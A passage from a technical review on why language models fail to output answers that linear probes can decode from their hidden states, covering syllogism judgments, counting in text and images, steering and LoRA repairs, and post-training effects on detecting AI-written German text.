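The cause of the lean toward YES is unclear. Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, before any post-training, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the base version of Qwen3-4B had almost none. These results count against their initial suspicion that training on human preferences separates answers from internal states.

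### Errors that no threshold fixes

In the other 30 combinations, the models had to answer with arbitrary symbols, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. The larger models' margins then often ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin did so almost every time, with an AUC of 0.03. Swapping the two labels would make its ranking nearly perfect, but no threshold helps, and accuracy with a fitted threshold stayed around 50 percent. This case fits none of the three regimes, because the model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments but attaches the wrong symbol to each.

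Qwen3-8B had a different problem, in that 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO when it could write freely. As a result, its accuracy was 84.8 percent, lower than the 4B model's 93.2 percent. When the researchers allowed only these two words, its accuracy was 94.3 percent. Karim and colleagues make the same distinction in their task between whether the model outputs any of the candidate values and whether it picks the right one. A margin between candidates measures only the second.

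All of these results come from English test questions written for the purpose and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. They also depend on one-word answers, for which the margin is a single number, and no such number exists for a proof or an explanation of a diagnosis.

### What a probe may be picking up

The diagnosis of misalignment depends on the probe actually measuring validity. Villuri and colleagues tested their probe by deleting the premises and leaving only the conclusion. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so most of the probe's success didn't depend on the premises. A negated sentence often sounds odd by itself, and a probe can detect that. When the altered conclusion instead used the same words with their roles exchanged, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, which is good evidence for a real judgment of validity.

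TruthfulQA, the source of one of the largest gaps in Park's study, has a similar problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six simple features of the answers in the benchmark's two-option version, including the number of negations, the share of hedging words and the length. Without access to the questions, it told true from false answers with 68.9 percent accuracy. Negation mattered most, because the benchmark is about popular misconceptions and the true answer often denies one. Park and colleagues used four options per question, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But a knowledge probe trained on TruthfulQA could have learned the same wording cues, so its 20-point lead is best taken as an upper limit on how much correct information the model encoded but didn't express in its answers.

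Free-form answers contain even more visible cues that a probe can use to predict correctness. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.818 for the probe on hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize from the text alone.

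Poor labels can make a probe seem to find a hidden signal when there is none. In one study, researchers first marked a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true one, and 15.7 percent passed. Two stronger models acting as judges accepted only 5.5 percent. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so a probe that detects the wording will seem to detect correctness.

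Other studies that use such controls find that they explain much of what probes achieve. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a reasoning trace by Qwen3 would end in the right answer. Their probe had an AUC of 0.81, while eleven features of the text gave 0.77 to 0.78. They also compared two kinds of wrong trace: those with a step after which almost no continuation succeeded, and those that could still have been saved at every point they checked. One probe rated the first kind as more likely to be correct 76 percent of the time, but a second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, did so only 40 percent of the time. What a state seems to contain can therefore depend on how the probe is trained. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for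 correctness did at most about 3 points better than features of the prompt, but a probe for whether a model would refuse or make something up did 7.4 points better.

Some probes detect more than surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes for truth with the accuracy that wording alone would give. After training on statements about which number is larger or smaller, a classifier using only wording scored 49 percent on statements about Spanish and English translations, which is about chance, while the published probes for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B both scored 97 percent. But when training covered only "larger than" and the test only "smaller than", the 13B model's probe was right 7 percent of the time, so it had learned something that reverses with the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request requires, using 220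 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes got all three parts of the label right in 60 percent of cases, compared with 36 to 39 percent for classifiers given only the text.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends two further precautions. The first is to use the same probe direction in every condition being compared, because a probe retrained for each condition can hide a change in the model or show one that did not happen. The second is to vary which symbol stands for which answer. If YES always means "valid", a probe for validity may only be detecting the word the model is about to output. The simplest form of this objection does not apply to the all-YES model, which was about to output the same word every time.

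### Signals that give no correction

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show how to repair the answer. Ruscio and Thompson took factual questions that eight models had got wrong and tried three ways of decoding the right first token from the middle layers. They succeeded on 23 to 43 percent of the failures, depending on the method and the model, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a control probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 percent. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support in the final state, the failures that the logit lens could decode recovered 7 to 16 points less often than others with a similar margin, although one would expect them to be the easiest to repair.

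In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the hazards (45 percent), but a linear probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

The researchers report this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but they subtract a detection rate at one threshold from an AUC, which covers all thresholds. The probe could also use the source of each case as a clue, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell physician-written cases from patient messages would have an AUC of about 0.83. Some of the difference between that and the probe's AUC of 0.982 presumably reflects knowledge of the hazards.

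Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of using internal signals to correct the misses. The best one shifted the hidden state by a fixed vector pointing from the average state for missed hazards to the average for recognised ones. At its strongest setting, it corrected 19 of 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had recognised. Strengthening middle-layer features associated with hazards changed no answers. Nobody tried a new threshold on the model's own score, which worked for Qwen3-0.6B, and free-text replies have no obvious score to threshold.

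Ming Liu's *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the clearest failure of this kind. Liu examined wrong traces on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten sampled traces. A probe on the state at the end of a trace could distinguish these lapses from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy. Always guessing the more common kind of error would be right 66.7 percent of the time, so the signal was modest, but it was statistically very reliable.

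Liu then tried to steer the model away from such lapses by adding fixed vectors to its hidden states. None of the 29 set-ups reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The steering did have an effect, since it changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers in the runs Liu examined closely, and the same code could steer whether a model refuses a request. But it did as much harm as good. Pushing every state along the average difference between correct and incorrect traces lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the direction associated with lapses lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

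Liu's explanation is that the signal for a lapse shares directions with the computation needed for the answer, so changing one disturbs the other. Consistent with this, a small non-linear network that learned how to edit each state did gain 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

A simpler reason not to expect much from the probe is that it indicates what kind of error a trace has made, not which option is correct. At the end of the prompt, before the trace, a probe barely predicted lapses (54.4 percent, with 50 for guessing). The lapse developed while the model was writing, so the model did not start with a finished answer that it then read out badly, and none of the three regimes describes this case.

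Prompts didn't help either. Liu tried ten, including worked examples without reasoning, and the best gained 0.6 points, well within chance. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer cut accuracy by 5.9 points. A majority vote over ten traces gained 7.4 points. The vote corrects every such lapse almost by definition, because Liu counted a wrong trace as a lapse only if most of the traces for that question were right. A probe for correctness was still useful for choosing among finished traces. Picking the highest-scoring of ten traces gained 5.3 points, and refusing to answer the 40 percent of questions with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points.

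## Why do models miscount items they represent correctly, and what repairs it?

Counting is the best-studied candidate for what Villuri and colleagues call misalignment, where a probe can recover the answer from the hidden state but the model's scores for the possible answers hardly reflect it. The prompt contains everything a model needs to count, so a wrong count can't come from a missing fact.

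Most of the models below are open, have at most 72 billion parameters and answer immediately. Leading models can count much further. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Anthropic's claude-fable-5 returned the exact count at nearly every length up to 317 items, then failed within a narrow range of lengths.

### A count that the digit rows ignore

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) presents the fullest case for a read-out fault that needs new weights. In most of the experiments, Qwen3-8B reads a short artificial passage that mentions various animals and is then asked, for example, how many cats are in it. The passages vary in length and spacing, so the amount of text alone doesn't determine the count. Choosing only among the digits 1 to 9, the model was right 13.7 percent of the time, barely above the 11.1 percent expected from guessing.

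Garcia then fitted linear probes that predict the count as a number. In most layers, the predictions explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the true counts (R² above 0.99), and at the last prompt token they passed that level by layer 2. Rounding a probe's prediction to a whole number gave the right count in 98.7 percent of cases.

To see why the output head doesn't use this information, Garcia compared the probe's weight vector with the output head's rows for number tokens. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 in every layer. This resembles the toy model whose output head did not use the verdict, but with 4,096 dimensions instead of two.

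Garcia attributes the miscounting to how training shapes the output head. Each time a digit comes next in the training text, the gradient pulls that digit's row towards the current hidden state. Most digits appear in dates, ordinals and numbered lists, so few of these states contain a count. Garcia tested this by fine-tuning only the nine digit rows. After 3,000 steps on sums such as "3+4=7", counting accuracy had fallen from 24.5 to 18.0 percent. Training the same rows on counting raised it to 51.5 percent. The rows therefore need training on digits that follow counts, not just on more digits.

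### Nine rows or the attention weights

Garcia compared retraining the output head's nine digit rows, which contain 36,864 parameters, with applying rank-16 LoRA to the attention query and value matrices in all 36 layers. The LoRA repair adds 7.67 million parameters and leaves the output head unchanged. The table shows the results in percent. Its last row is a ceiling, which Garcia obtained by forcing the model to output the probe's rounded count.

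| Qwen3-8B | Next token, digits only | Next token, whole vocabulary | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| LoRA on queries and values | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |
| Probe's count forced into the output | 98.7 | not tested | 96.0 |

The 83.1 percent figure is the average of five runs, which scored between 71.5 and 89.0 percent on a mix of counting animals, counting letters and adding. The 7.2 percent baseline is for counting animals alone, and on that task three runs scored 94.5 to 97.0 percent.

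Retraining the rows works well as long as the model has to answer with a digit. It did better on other tasks than on animals, raising accuracy from 49.3 to 98.0 percent on letter counting and from 57.7 to 99.2 percent on list length. On animals, it raised the larger Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 11.0 to 58.2 percent. When Garcia assigned the retrained rows to the wrong digits, accuracy fell slightly below the baseline, so the gain depends on each digit having its own row.

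In free generation, a digit must also outscore some 150,000 other tokens. The digit rows are shorter than average, and at the end of the prompt a space, a newline or a punctuation mark usually scores higher. Tripling the length of the rows without changing their direction raised accuracy over the whole vocabulary from 0 to 26.5 percent, about the same as the accuracy on those prompts when only digits are compared. Row length therefore affects whether the model outputs a digit at all, but which digit it outputs depends on the direction of the rows.

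Where the model writes its answer also matters. In a separate test with 2,000 prompts, the unchanged model wrote a digit within eight tokens 99.7 percent of the time, and its first number was right 25.5 percent of the time. With the retrained rows, it never wrote a digit within eight tokens. Garcia had fitted the rows to hidden states at the end of the prompt, but the model normally writes its digit a few tokens later, from a different state. LoRA on attention changes the states at every position, so it can make the count readable wherever the model writes the digit.

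This explanation is plausible, but part of the 0 percent must come from how Garcia trained the digit rows. Replacing those rows leaves the scores of all other tokens unchanged, so the original and repaired models write identical text until one of them picks a digit. The original almost always picks one, so the new rows must have pushed the digits below some other token at the point where the old rows ranked a digit first. This is a side effect of Garcia's training, which only taught the rows to rank digits against each other.

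The 60.3 percent in the middle column comes from output-head rows that Garcia trained differently, to beat the strongest other token by a margin. The 0.0 next to it must come from different rows or different prompts. Greedy decoding always starts with the top-scoring token in the whole vocabulary, so a model that ranks the right digit first 60 percent of the time should generate it about as often on the same prompts. The evidence that an output-head repair fails in free text is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

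The retrained rows also did much worse in the middle of the range. With only digits allowed, they got 92 percent right when the answer was 1 and 100 percent when it was 2, but 31 percent for 7 and 72 percent for 9. Garcia blames competition from other tokens, which can't be the reason here, because the test excluded them. A better explanation may be the shape of the problem. If the state contains the count $c$ along one direction, nine rows can turn it into a digit by giving each digit $k$ the score

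$$z_k = k\,c - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2,$$

which is highest for the whole number nearest to $c$. A middle digit then wins only in a narrow strip between its two neighbours, while 1 and 9 each have a neighbour on one side only. Any scatter in the states does the most damage in the middle, and Garcia found a lot of it: 84 percent of the variance in the final states was between prompts with the same count.

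### What prompts did for the same weights

Garcia also tried CoT and few-shot prompts, which scored at most 12.0 percent, compared with 11.3 for the plain prompt. This test measured only the token right after the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. It shows that asking for reasoning doesn't by itself make the count readable, but it didn't measure the effect of a written trace.

When Garcia wrapped the questions in the model's chat template, the first token was the right digit in 22 percent of cases, but the finished answer was right in 91 percent. The weights, including the digit rows, did not change. The reasoning trace avoided the fault, probably because its last step could copy a number already in the text.

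The 69-point difference isn't a clean measure of what reasoning adds, because this model's first token is usually a marker that opens its reasoning rather than its answer.

The chat template helps even before the model writes anything. In another comparison, it raised digits-only accuracy from 48.8 to 65.5 percent. It also brought the count directions closer to the digit rows, raising their average cosine from 0.010 to 0.015. The cosine rose in 29 of the 37 sets of hidden states, though both averages are close to what random directions would give.

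Changing the weights can undo what the prompt achieves. When Garcia inserted digit rows trained on the artificial passages and used the chat format, accuracy fell from 91 percent to about 45. Rows trained in the chat format instead raised the first-token score there from 20.4 to 99.9 percent. Rows trained on natural-language questions didn't help on the artificial passages. Trained rows seem to help only in the format they were trained on, probably because the model encodes the count differently in each format.

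Garcia reports no self-consistency condition. Voting over direct answers would help little, since a model that is right 7 percent of the time presumably favours a wrong digit on most questions. Finished traces are right 91 percent of the time, so voting over them could correct occasional slips.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested written steps more fairly in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They asked seven chat models how many items were in a bracketed list of 3 to 15 words. Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5 percent of lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Linear probes still recovered the true count for 85 to 96 percent of the lists each model got wrong.

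Rewording the question didn't help. With three other phrasings, Qwen2.5-32B still scored 80 to 92 points lower on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items than on lists of 10, 12 and 14. When the prompt made the model list the items before giving the number, the gap disappeared and accuracy rose to between 98 and 100 percent. Gemma 2 27B did equally well, and OLMo 2 32B reached 97 percent on odd lengths and 100 percent on even ones. So a prompt can repair this failure if the model writes out the steps. The model may have counted again while listing, in which case it didn't need the count the probe found to produce its answer.

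A model trained to reason doesn't necessarily do this unprompted. When asked the ordinary question, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still scored 39 points lower on odd lengths than on even ones. Ait Hou and colleagues didn't test the listing prompt on it.

### How much the angles explain

Two unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost always nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the average size of their cosine is about

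$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

or 0.012 for Qwen3-8B. Garcia's average of 0.016 is statistically indistinguishable from chance, which fits the claim that training never linked the digit rows to the count. Comparisons within the same model support this. A probe for the token that the model was about to output had a cosine of 0.115 with the output head, several times higher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the cosines between a probe and the rows for A, B, C and D were 0.31 to 0.48. The model got 70.2 percent of those questions right, and retraining the rows lowered this to 55.6, so there was no such fault to repair.

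But a small cosine doesn't stop a direction from affecting the scores. If the state changes by $\Delta h$, the logit of a token with row $w$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta.$$

The digit rows have an average length of 1.455. If a higher count moved the normalised state by 30 units, about half its typical length, a cosine of 0.04 with a digit's row would raise that digit's logit by 1.7 and multiply its odds against an unaffected token by almost six. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even an output matrix with random entries can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The accuracy depends on whether the earlier layers produce states that suit the matrix.

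A probe's weight vector has to separate the count from everything else that varies, so it may not point in the direction the state moves when the count rises. The difference between the average states for different counts measures that movement more directly. Its cosine with the number rows was 0.038, three times the random level, though Garcia still describes this as near random.

The strongest evidence against relying on the angles is that the model can count well even when the cosines are near zero, so near-zero cosines can't be sufficient for the failure. Training the digit rows on counting doubled accuracy, yet the cosine rose only to 0.028, still within the range that Garcia calls misaligned. On 540 natural-language questions about everyday things such as birds, tools and books, the unchanged model was right 88.7 percent of the time with a cosine of 0.015. The probe scored 96.3 percent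 on the same questions, which leaves a gap of at most about 8 points to explain.

Nor do the angles explain why LoRA works. Garcia trained it on different parts of the network, once each, and measured both accuracy in free generation and the median rank of the right digit when applying the logit lens to the last layer:

| Where Garcia applied LoRA | Accuracy | Rank of the right digit |
|---|---|---|
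| Keys only | 49.5% | 1 |
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Queries only | 67.0% | 14 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| Values only | 68.0% | 229 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 96.0% | 3,384 |

If LoRA worked by making the count readable to the output head, models with better ranks should be more accurate. Instead, the least accurate model has the best rank and the most accurate has the worst. On a web page about the paper, also called *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia writes that this test was meant to show that queries and values were the right target and that it "showed the opposite". Garcia interprets the result to mean that the feed-forward version works through general capacity and only the query-and-value version repairs the route to the output. This interpretation reconciles the result with the theory but isn't independent evidence for it. The rank may also be a poor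 measure of free generation, since a model can write a space before the digit.

Garcia reports that the right digit's median rank in the unchanged model was about 56,000 and that LoRA on queries and values improved it to 1. But in another measurement in the same paper, the right digit ranked between 9th and 93rd before any repair, depending on the count. The logit lens on the last layer should give the model's real scores, so these two results are hard to reconcile unless the prompts or positions differed.

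Baseline accuracy also varies. The unchanged model scored 0.1, 7.2, 25.5 or 38.8 percent in free generation, depending on the wording and the token limit, and Garcia warns against comparing these figures. The query-and-value LoRA that scored 63.5 percent in the table above scored at least 94.5 percent on the same task in the main experiment.

The repairs are better evidence than the geometry that the fault lies somewhere between the encoded count and the output. After a small change to its weights, a model that nearly always miscounted gives the right count nearly every time, in free text and without a reasoning trace. This doesn't show that the fault is in the output head.

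The fault also appears only in certain tasks. On GSM8K problems with one-digit answers, probes at the end of the prompt found essentially nothing (R² of about zero), and retraining the rows gained only 3 points. As with Parity, the model has to compute these answers as it writes. On DROP, a reading test that involves some counting, retraining the rows gained 8 points.

### Late layers that replace the count

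A rival explanation is that late layers override a correct count that would otherwise have reached the output. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Several answered 1 almost every time. Yet probes on the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers.

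They then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points, and its feed-forward block widened it by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening came from the last feed-forward block.

This is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. Datta and colleagues used only questions that the model had got wrong, so some component had to put the wrong answer ahead. Their measure also can't distinguish a layer that promotes a default answer of 1 from one that demotes the right answer. Some of the information also never reached the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Probes there stayed below 80 percent accuracy in every layer of Qwen2.5-3B. Datta and colleagues did not test a repair.

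In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) removed blocks suspected of causing miscounts. Given "apple" ten times in a row, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. The logit lens showed these numbers becoming dominant at a feed-forward block 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network. Removing that block from the 1B model never corrected a wrong answer. In the 3B model, replacing the block's output with an average from other prompts changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11 and gave the right answer for eleven. The block contributes to the error, but it doesn't simply overwrite a correct answer that the model has already computed.

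The 3B model correctly answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, and also with two of four rewordings of the question. With the separators, the same block pushed towards the right answer, but with one of the successful rewordings it still pushed towards the wrong one. None of the separators helped the 1B model, so whether a prompt can get around the fault depends on the model as well as the wording.

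These small models may not have counted well in the first place. Venkatesh's probes used 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and each prompt was one word longer than the last, so a probe could do well by detecting the length of the text. Ait Hou and colleagues found a different limit. Their probe on Qwen2.5-32B, trained on lists of up to 10 items, predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15. It worked much better when training left out only one length at a time. A probe can read the lengths it was trained on, and those in between, from the model's state, but the state doesn't seem to represent number in a general way that extends to longer lists.

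Ait Hou and colleagues also tried the same late-layer repair across models. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward block corrected 20 to 25 percent of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar mistakes. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, it fixed 84 answers and broke 182. The bias towards even numbers existed before instruction tuning and grew with it. In the 32B model, the gap on common words widened from 47 to 77 points.

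Two ICML 2026 papers divide along the same lines. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, attribute the fault to the output head, as Garcia does. They found that the digit vectors were orthogonal to the count, and they restored single-digit counting by up to 80 percent in six models by applying LoRA to the output matrix. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, studied larger counts in two models of about 30 billion parameters. Suppressing late feed-forward blocks improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20 percent without reducing it on low ones. The average states for neighbouring high counts were also three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts. A linear probe can still separate them, but with less margin for error.

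The two explanations can both be partly right. If a digit row barely responds to the count, the choice depends on whatever else is in the state, including a default answer that a late block adds. This would also explain why Garcia's LoRA on feed-forward blocks did so well, since it could have changed the blocks that add the wrong number.

Some counting failures come from missing information. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) trained small transformers from scratch and found that accuracy dropped sharply once the hidden states had fewer dimensions than there were different tokens to count. A new output head can't fix these failures, because the hidden state is too small to store the count.

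### Counting in images and video

Models that take images make similar mistakes. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on pictures of one to nine objects. As in the study by Park and colleagues, one probe predicted the true count and another predicted the model's answer. The probe for the true count reached its best accuracy in earlier layers than the probe for the answer, and the two mostly relied on different directions.

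Moving InternVL2-1B's hidden state along the probe's directions raised the model's accuracy on one set of pictures from about 27 to 46 percent, while random directions didn't help. But each move went from the model's wrong answer towards the right one, so it required knowing the right answer beforehand, as did Mehrafarin and Konstas's state changes.

The other method does not need the correct answers when it is in use. When a probe trained to detect errors finds one, the method asks the model again, with a prompt saying that its previous answer was "definitely wrong". This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average. The largest gain was for InternVL2-4B on objects of different colours and shapes, from 34.6 to 50.2 percent. Asking again every time did just as well there, at 50.9 percent, so the gain came from the second prompt rather than the probe. For InternVL2-1B on the same pictures, asking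 every time lowered accuracy from 26.5 to 23.5 percent, while asking only when the probe detected an error raised it to 31.8 percent.

The second prompt could improve accuracy without bringing out the hidden count, because telling the model that its answer is wrong rules out one of nine options. If the error detector were perfect, guessing among the other eight would correct an eighth of the errors. That would add 9.2 points for InternVL2-1B on these pictures, but the actual gain was 5.3. For the 4B model, guessing would add 8.2 points and the actual gain was 15.6, so that model must have used more than elimination.

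*RepProbe* (2026) compares the two read-outs more directly, in models that count repeated actions in a video. Its linear probe uses the same final state as the output head and is no more powerful, yet its counts are much more accurate than the model's answers. This points to the last step as the source of much of the error, though the probe has the advantage of being trained on exactly this task.

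A prompt can also help by pointing the model to the right way of counting, which is unrelated to the read-out. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 real photographs with decoys, and frontier models got fewer than half of the counts right. Cues to the right procedure raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 points. The models could carry out this procedure but didn't choose it unaided, and longer thinking often widened the gap between cued and uncued questions.

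## What does post-training change between representation and answer?

Ordinary post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Unlike the counting repairs, which targeted one known fault, it isn't aimed at any particular read-out. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a similar method then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning often follows. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that these stages add little knowledge and mostly teach format and style, an idea known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. If so, post-training should leave a model's internal representations mostly intact and change how the model turns them into answers. Laubrock tested this by comparing six base models with their post-trained versions.

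### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgment, separates two ways of judging badly. Suppose a judge has to spot texts written by AI. The hit rate $H$ is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of human texts that it calls AI. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the sensitivity $d'$ and the criterion $c$ are

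$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

Sensitivity ($d'$) measures how well the judge tells AI text from human text, and the criterion ($c$) measures how reluctant the judge is to answer "AI". A judge that answers "AI" for 70 percent of AI texts and 40 percent of human texts has a $d'$ of 0.78 and a $c$ of −0.14. If the judge becomes more cautious and these rates fall to 40 and 15 percent, $d'$ is still 0.78, but $c$ rises to 0.64.

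The threshold offset behind Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES is a criterion effect. Shifting a threshold is equivalent to adding one constant to every text's margin, so it can't change which of two texts has the higher margin. Laubrock calculates sensitivity from this ranking, as $d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC})$. When an AI text is paired with a human text, the AI text gets the higher score for "AI" in 50 percent of pairs at a $d'$ of 0, 76 percent at 1, and 24 percent at −1. A negative $d'$ therefore means that the scores tend to rank human texts above AI texts, and changing the threshold can neither cause nor correct this.

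Training can shift the criterion alone. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether it would be wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Most models answered Yes too rarely. The researchers added a vector to a model's hidden states that made it answer Yes more often, then trained an unmodified copy to match the resulting probabilities. In four models, this shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, and accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points. Training on correct answers changed both sensitivity and the criterion, and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

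The shifted criterion carried over to six other benchmarks, but the gain in sensitivity did not do so reliably. Shifting the criterion alone may not require training. Dong and colleagues used fifty labelled examples to choose a constant to add to the answer token's score, and this worked as well as steering the hidden states in 19 of 20 comparisons.

### Recognising AI-written text

Laubrock asked models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages (cut to 25 words), 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, so no model could have seen them in training. The table shows the sensitivity of the answers from each base model and from its final post-trained version, both given the same plain prompt.

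| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
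| Linear probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across the six model families (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a judge that starts at chance, a fall of this size lowers the share of correctly ranked pairs from 50 to about 40 percent. The average fall across three versions of the prompt was similar (0.29), but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with every version. The result therefore holds on average but is weak evidence about any single model and type of text.

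The probes did far better than the answers, but that didn't require a sophisticated understanding of authorship. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, so the models mostly failed to use ordinary cues of vocabulary and style. Most post-trained models took long words, adjectives and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI. In the chats this was backwards, because the AI messages, written by models told to sound like someone in a private group chat, used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suspects the models rely on an outdated stereotype of AI writing but could not test this directly.

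The cues also differ between kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order too. A fixed rule that works on one kind of text but misleads on another can therefore produce a negative $d'$, even if the model isn't reversing a general sense of authorship.

The models gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions, so the answers alone would probably have suggested a bad threshold. For larger models, that may be the right diagnosis. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each recognised at most 14 percent of the chat messages they had written. But Claude's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so its main problem was the threshold.

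Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's sensitivity fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at this stage and ended at −0.44 after DPO and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) similarly found that the direction of a probe for whether a model is being tested changed between the base model and the SFT model, then stayed almost the same.

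Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo-2-7B lists that paired entities with tasks and asked for one entity's task. SFT cut the errors from 194 to 58 in 400 questions, and the later stages reduced them only to 48. A probe's accuracy also rose from 79 to 95 percent during SFT, so the improvement wasn't confined to the read-out. The raw data for this comparison aren't public.

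### What examples and base rates can do

Labelled examples in the prompt corrected part of the mapping from cues to answers, but they helped both the base models and their post-trained versions, and the gap between them remained. Two examples hardly helped, while 16 reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. With 16 examples each, the post-trained version still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons that Laubrock made. On the chats, Gemma 3 4B reached a sensitivity of 0.48 before post-training and only −0.27 after it. If post-training had only given the models a wrong idea of what AI text looks like, the examples should have corrected it.

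A sentence stating how many of the texts are by AI mainly moves the criterion. If the stated share rises from 20 to 80 percent, an ideal judge's log-odds for "AI" rise by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$$

for every text. The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93, and by different amounts for different texts. Post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general, which accounts for part of this. Still, a sentence meant to correct the threshold can push it much too far, and how far depends on the model and the wording.

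### Combining two checkpoints

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same layers in the same order, so researchers can combine them into a hybrid, a method called model stitching. The first few layers come from one version and the rest from the other, with the hidden states passed between them unchanged. If post-training had changed only the output head, the hybrid would behave like whichever version supplied the head.

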